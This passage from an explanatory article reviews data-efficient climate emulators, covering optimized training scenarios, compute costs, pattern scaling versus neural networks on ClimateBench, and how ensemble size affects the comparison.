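Womack and colleagues ran every MESM scenario 30 times and trained on the averages, so their single optimized path required about 19,500 simulated years. The baseline also had 30 runs per scenario, so the ratio of simulated years between the two is unchanged. But few centres could run an ESM that many times.

With five runs per scenario, as ScenarioMIP recommends, the six standard scenarios and their historical period take 8,125 simulated years. Five runs of one optimized path would take 3,250. A centre could instead run the optimized path twelve times in about as many simulated years as the standard scenarios take. Averaging twelve runs instead of five would reduce the remaining noise by about a third.

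Lütjens and colleagues estimate that running a 250-year scenario five times with a German ESM would cost about $325,000 on rented cloud computers, or $260 per simulated year. At that price, five runs of each scenario would cost $2.1 million for the standard set, $1.7 million for two optimized paths and $0.85 million for one.

Fewer simulated years also mean less averaging of noise during training. When a modeller fits a straight line, the variance of the estimated slope is

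σ² / (n s²)

where σ is the noise, n is the number of years and s is the spread of the input. With 650 years instead of 1,625, the input needs 1.6 times the spread to give an equally precise slope. Optimized paths do swing widely, so they may well make up for their shorter length. An ESM test with equal numbers of simulated years on both sides would show whether they do.

### What the baseline needed

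The ratio of six to one comes from a baseline emulator that Womack and colleagues always train on all six scenarios, which may be more data than it needs. Two of the scenarios, H-ext and VLLO-ext, span strong warming, a small overshoot and several centuries of slow adjustment. If an emulator trained on those two were as accurate as the baseline, the saving would be two to one in scenarios and 950 to 650 in new simulated years.

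A learning curve would show how much ordinary data one optimized path replaces. The modeller trains the baseline network on one standard scenario, then two, and so on up to six, and plots the error against the number of simulated years. That amount is the number of years where the curve reaches the optimized emulator's error. If the curve flattens out above that error, no number of similar scenarios would match it, which would support the researchers' argument about variety.

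The baseline is also the researchers' own network rather than an emulator that anyone uses for projections. This is sound for measuring the effect of training data, because the two emulators otherwise have the same structure. But the comparison leaves out the main alternatives that someone choosing an emulator would consider.

### A varied path without the optimization

An optimized path is more varied than the standard scenarios and, unlike them, is tuned to the target set by an algorithm. To separate the two effects, Womack and colleagues trained emulators on synthetic data that were highly varied but not optimized. The optimized emulators did better than the best of these in every configuration except on the DECK, with and without information leakage.

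The comparison is a fairly demanding control because it uses the best unoptimized emulator, and the result is good evidence that the optimization contributes something beyond variety. However, the main text gives only the direction of the result, not its size. The size matters to a modelling centre because, if a hand-drawn path achieved most of the gain, the centre could skip the differentiable model and the thousands of training rounds.

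Womack's bell-shaped starting guess for CO2 matched the baseline before the first update. On the simple model, most of the saving in scenarios therefore required no optimization, which suggests that variety alone provides much of the benefit.

The exception for the DECK is consistent with the conflict between sudden shocks and gradual policy paths, since a varied path that nobody tuned involves no compromise between the two. A modelling centre that mainly wants to emulate idealized experiments may do better with a path designed by hand.

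### Pattern scaling against deep learning

The obvious simpler method to compare with is pattern scaling, which fits a straight line for each place. Lütjens and colleagues tested it on ClimateBench against much larger neural networks. Selin, senior author on the PNAS study, also co-authored that comparison.

ClimateBench contains simulations by NorESM, the Norwegian ESM. An emulator receives cumulative CO2 emissions, methane emissions, and maps of sulfur dioxide and black carbon emissions, and has to predict maps of four quantities for a medium-emissions scenario from 2080 to 2100. The six training experiments include a lower scenario and two higher ones, so the test mostly requires interpolation.

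An earlier test had given pattern scaling an unfair advantage by supplying the true global temperature of the test scenario. Lütjens and colleagues removed it by estimating that temperature from cumulative CO2 emissions x:

T = wx + b

yᵢ = wᵢT + bᵢ

Here yᵢ is the local change in grid cell i, and the slopes w and offsets b come from ordinary linear regression. Suppose the globe warms by 0.45 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes of CO2 and one Arctic cell warms by 2.5 °C per degree of global warming. With both offsets at zero, 4,000 gigatonnes would warm the globe by 1.8 °C and the cell by 4.5 °C. The method does not account for methane or aerosols.

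The table compares it with ClimaX, a large network that previously had the best results, and with the CNN-LSTM, a smaller network that uses data from the past ten years. The scores measure errors on the map, so lower is better. ClimateBench and the MIT study normalize the scores differently, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Quantity | Pattern scaling | ClimaX | CNN-LSTM | Spread among NorESM's own runs |
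|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.107 | 0.052 |
| Difference between daily high and low temperature | 8.02 | 6.69 | 9.92 | 2.51 |
| Precipitation | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Heavy precipitation (90th percentile) | 2.25 | 2.68 | 2.61 | 1.76 |

Pattern scaling had the lowest error for three of the four quantities, although it has only about 28,000 adjustable numbers and ClimaX has 108 million. The exception was the daily temperature range, which depends strongly on aerosols. The benchmark also scores global averages and a combination of both measures. Across all twelve scores, pattern scaling and ClimaX each did better than the other on six.

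The neural networks' scores also depend on chance. When another team retrained the CNN-LSTM, its error for the daily temperature range fell from 9.92 to 7.47, while its temperature error rose from 0.107 to 0.123. Lütjens and colleagues found that training this network from different random starting weights produces quite different solutions, so they averaged its scores over 20 training runs.

### How chance weather changed the ranking

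The result for precipitation surprised the researchers, because rainfall responds nonlinearly to warming. They suspected the data in the ClimateBench benchmark, which averages only three simulations per scenario. That leaves a lot of random variation, including fluctuations that last for decades, and a flexible network can fit these as if they were responses to emissions.

To test this, they used an ESM from the Max Planck Institute in Germany, with 50 simulations per scenario. They trained both methods on averages of 1 to 50 simulations, drew 20 random subsets of each size, and always scored the predictions against the average of all 50.

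For precipitation, pattern scaling was more accurate when the training data averaged three simulations. The two methods were about equal at six, and the CNN-LSTM was more accurate with more. With all 50, its regional error was 0.0748 mm per day, compared with 0.0785 for pattern scaling. The CNN-LSTM was also more accurate on some subsets of three, so a different set of simulations might have reversed the original ranking on ClimateBench.

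Statisticians explain such a reversal by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains no matter how good the data are, and variance is the error from fitting noise. Suppose that, when trained on the average of n simulations, a straight line has a bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.06/n, while a network has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.54/n.

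| Simulations averaged | Expected squared error, straight line | Expected squared error, network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.190 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.091 | 0.021 |

Pattern scaling always predicted temperature more accurately than the CNN-LSTM. With 50 simulations, its regional error was 0.099 °C, compared with 0.135 °C for the CNN-LSTM, and its error for the global average was 0.027 °C, compared with 0.068 °C. The true relationship is so close to linear that the network's flexibility brought little benefit.

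### What this means for the MIT emulator

The MIT emulators train on temperatures from the simple model, which have no random variation, and on 30-run averages from MESM, which have very little. A flexible emulator does best in these conditions. With the three to five simulations that many centres provide, both the baseline and the optimized emulator would probably lose accuracy. It is hard to predict how much, because the MIT network for CO2 has only 113 adjustable numbers, compared with almost half a million in the CNN-LSTM, and so has far less capacity to memorize noise.

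Temperature is also the quantity on which pattern scaling, a simpler method, is strongest, but Womack and colleagues report no comparison with it. On the German ESM, pattern scaling's regional temperature error was 27% lower than the network's. Training on the optimized sinusoidal path reduced the error on Priority 2 by almost the same percentage relative to the MIT baseline. The two figures come from different models and tests, but they suggest that switching to a simpler method can reduce error as much as better training data can.

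Pattern scaling also needs little data. Suppose a region's temperature varies randomly by 0.5 °C, independently each year, and a 250-year run covers global warming evenly from 0 to 4 °C. The regional slope then has a standard error of about 0.03 °C per degree, or less than 0.1 °C at 3 °C of global warming. A historical run and one future scenario together cover about 250 years, less than half the length of the optimized path.

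The MIT study's harder tests would favor its own emulator over a regression on cumulative CO2. The regression predicts no change from cuts in sulfur emissions, so it would fail the pollution-control scenarios and the aerosols-only test. It would also do poorly on overshoot scenarios. ClimateBench includes neither kind of test, and pattern scaling lost on the one ClimateBench variable that aerosols strongly influence.

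A stronger baseline would be the simple climate model itself, combined with pattern scaling. The simple model has a memory and responds to aerosols, and a linear fit for each latitude band could convert its global temperature into a regional pattern. Anyone who has completed the optimization already has the calibrated model, so this alternative would take almost no extra work. On steadily warming paths, the recalibrated model matched MESM's global temperature so closely that it may be hard to beat with a small network. The network would be most likely to do better on paths that stabilize or cool after very strong warming, where the simple model did worst.

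This competitor wouldn't have that weakness in the experiments on the simple model, because the climate being emulated there is the simple model itself, and its own equations would score perfectly. Those experiments can therefore compare training sets, but they can't show that a network is worth using.

### What FastMIP could add

A comparison across many emulators would show whether the optimized path helps methods other than the MIT network. The larger project that Womack and colleagues propose could build on the FastMIP pilot, which Windisch and colleagues presented in a May 2026 preprint.

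In such a project, each team could train its emulator twice, once on standard scenarios and once on optimized ones, with the same number of simulated years. The organizers would then score both versions on scenarios that nobody had used for training or optimization. An improvement across most emulators would mean that the advantage comes from the data. If only small neural networks improved, the optimized scenarios would mainly suit the emulator the optimizer used.

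Some emulators might get worse, and pattern scaling is a likely example because it did so badly in the box models after training on a sudden step. Response functions would probably benefit from the same variation. Since many groups use the output of one ESM, a centre would have to weigh gains for some emulators against losses for others.

The comparison should therefore include pattern scaling trained on each of the two sets. The optimized network would have to outperform the best version of pattern scaling, whichever training set it used.

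### Other emulators that need little data

Several other emulators train on small datasets. Their figures sound comparable, but each refers to a different task.

| Emulator | What it predicts | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| MIT network, one optimized path | Yearly temperature from emissions, globally or by latitude band | About 650 years; averages of 30 runs with MESM |
| METEOR | Yearly maps of temperature and precipitation from emissions | A historical run, one future scenario and a CO2 quadrupling |
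| AeroGP | Maps of the temperature change caused by aerosols | About 5,800 simulated years |
| LUCIE | The state of the atmosphere six hours later | As little as two years of weather data |

METEOR's task is the closest to the MIT network's. Its three experiments cover about 400 years at the usual lengths of the previous CMIP phase, fewer than one optimized path covers. Modelling centres already have these runs. METEOR can use so little data because it assumes that the responses to different agents add up and that each one follows a few fixed timescales. The MIT network's inputs also have a few fixed timescales built in, but the network doesn't assume that the responses add up, so it has to learn from its data how they combine.

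LUCIE trains on more than 99% fewer years than the MIT network, two against 650, but this overstates the data saved because each of LUCIE's years contains far more data. LUCIE learns how the weather develops from one moment to the next, and two years of six-hourly data contain 2,920 examples, each with global maps of several variables. The MIT network gets one global temperature per year from the simple model, or 650 numbers in all. Two years of weather also contain almost no information about how the climate responds to a century of emissions. LUCIE can generate weather in a given climate, which the MIT network can't do, and it takes few resources because it trains on so little data.

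Data is measured differently again for downscaling, where a network learns to add local detail to a coarse climate model's output by training on pairs of coarse and detailed simulations. Choosing the training set carefully can reduce the number of detailed simulations, but each new scenario still requires a run of the coarse model, which an emulator that starts from emissions avoids.

Simulated years are a poor unit for comparing such different tasks. One year of a high-resolution model can take thousands of times as much computing as one year of MESM, and a year of hourly maps contains far more information than a yearly average. A fairer way to compare two emulators that predict the same quantity is to count the processor-hours each takes to reach a given error on the same test scenarios. That count should include calibration runs, every ensemble member and any failed attempts at optimization.
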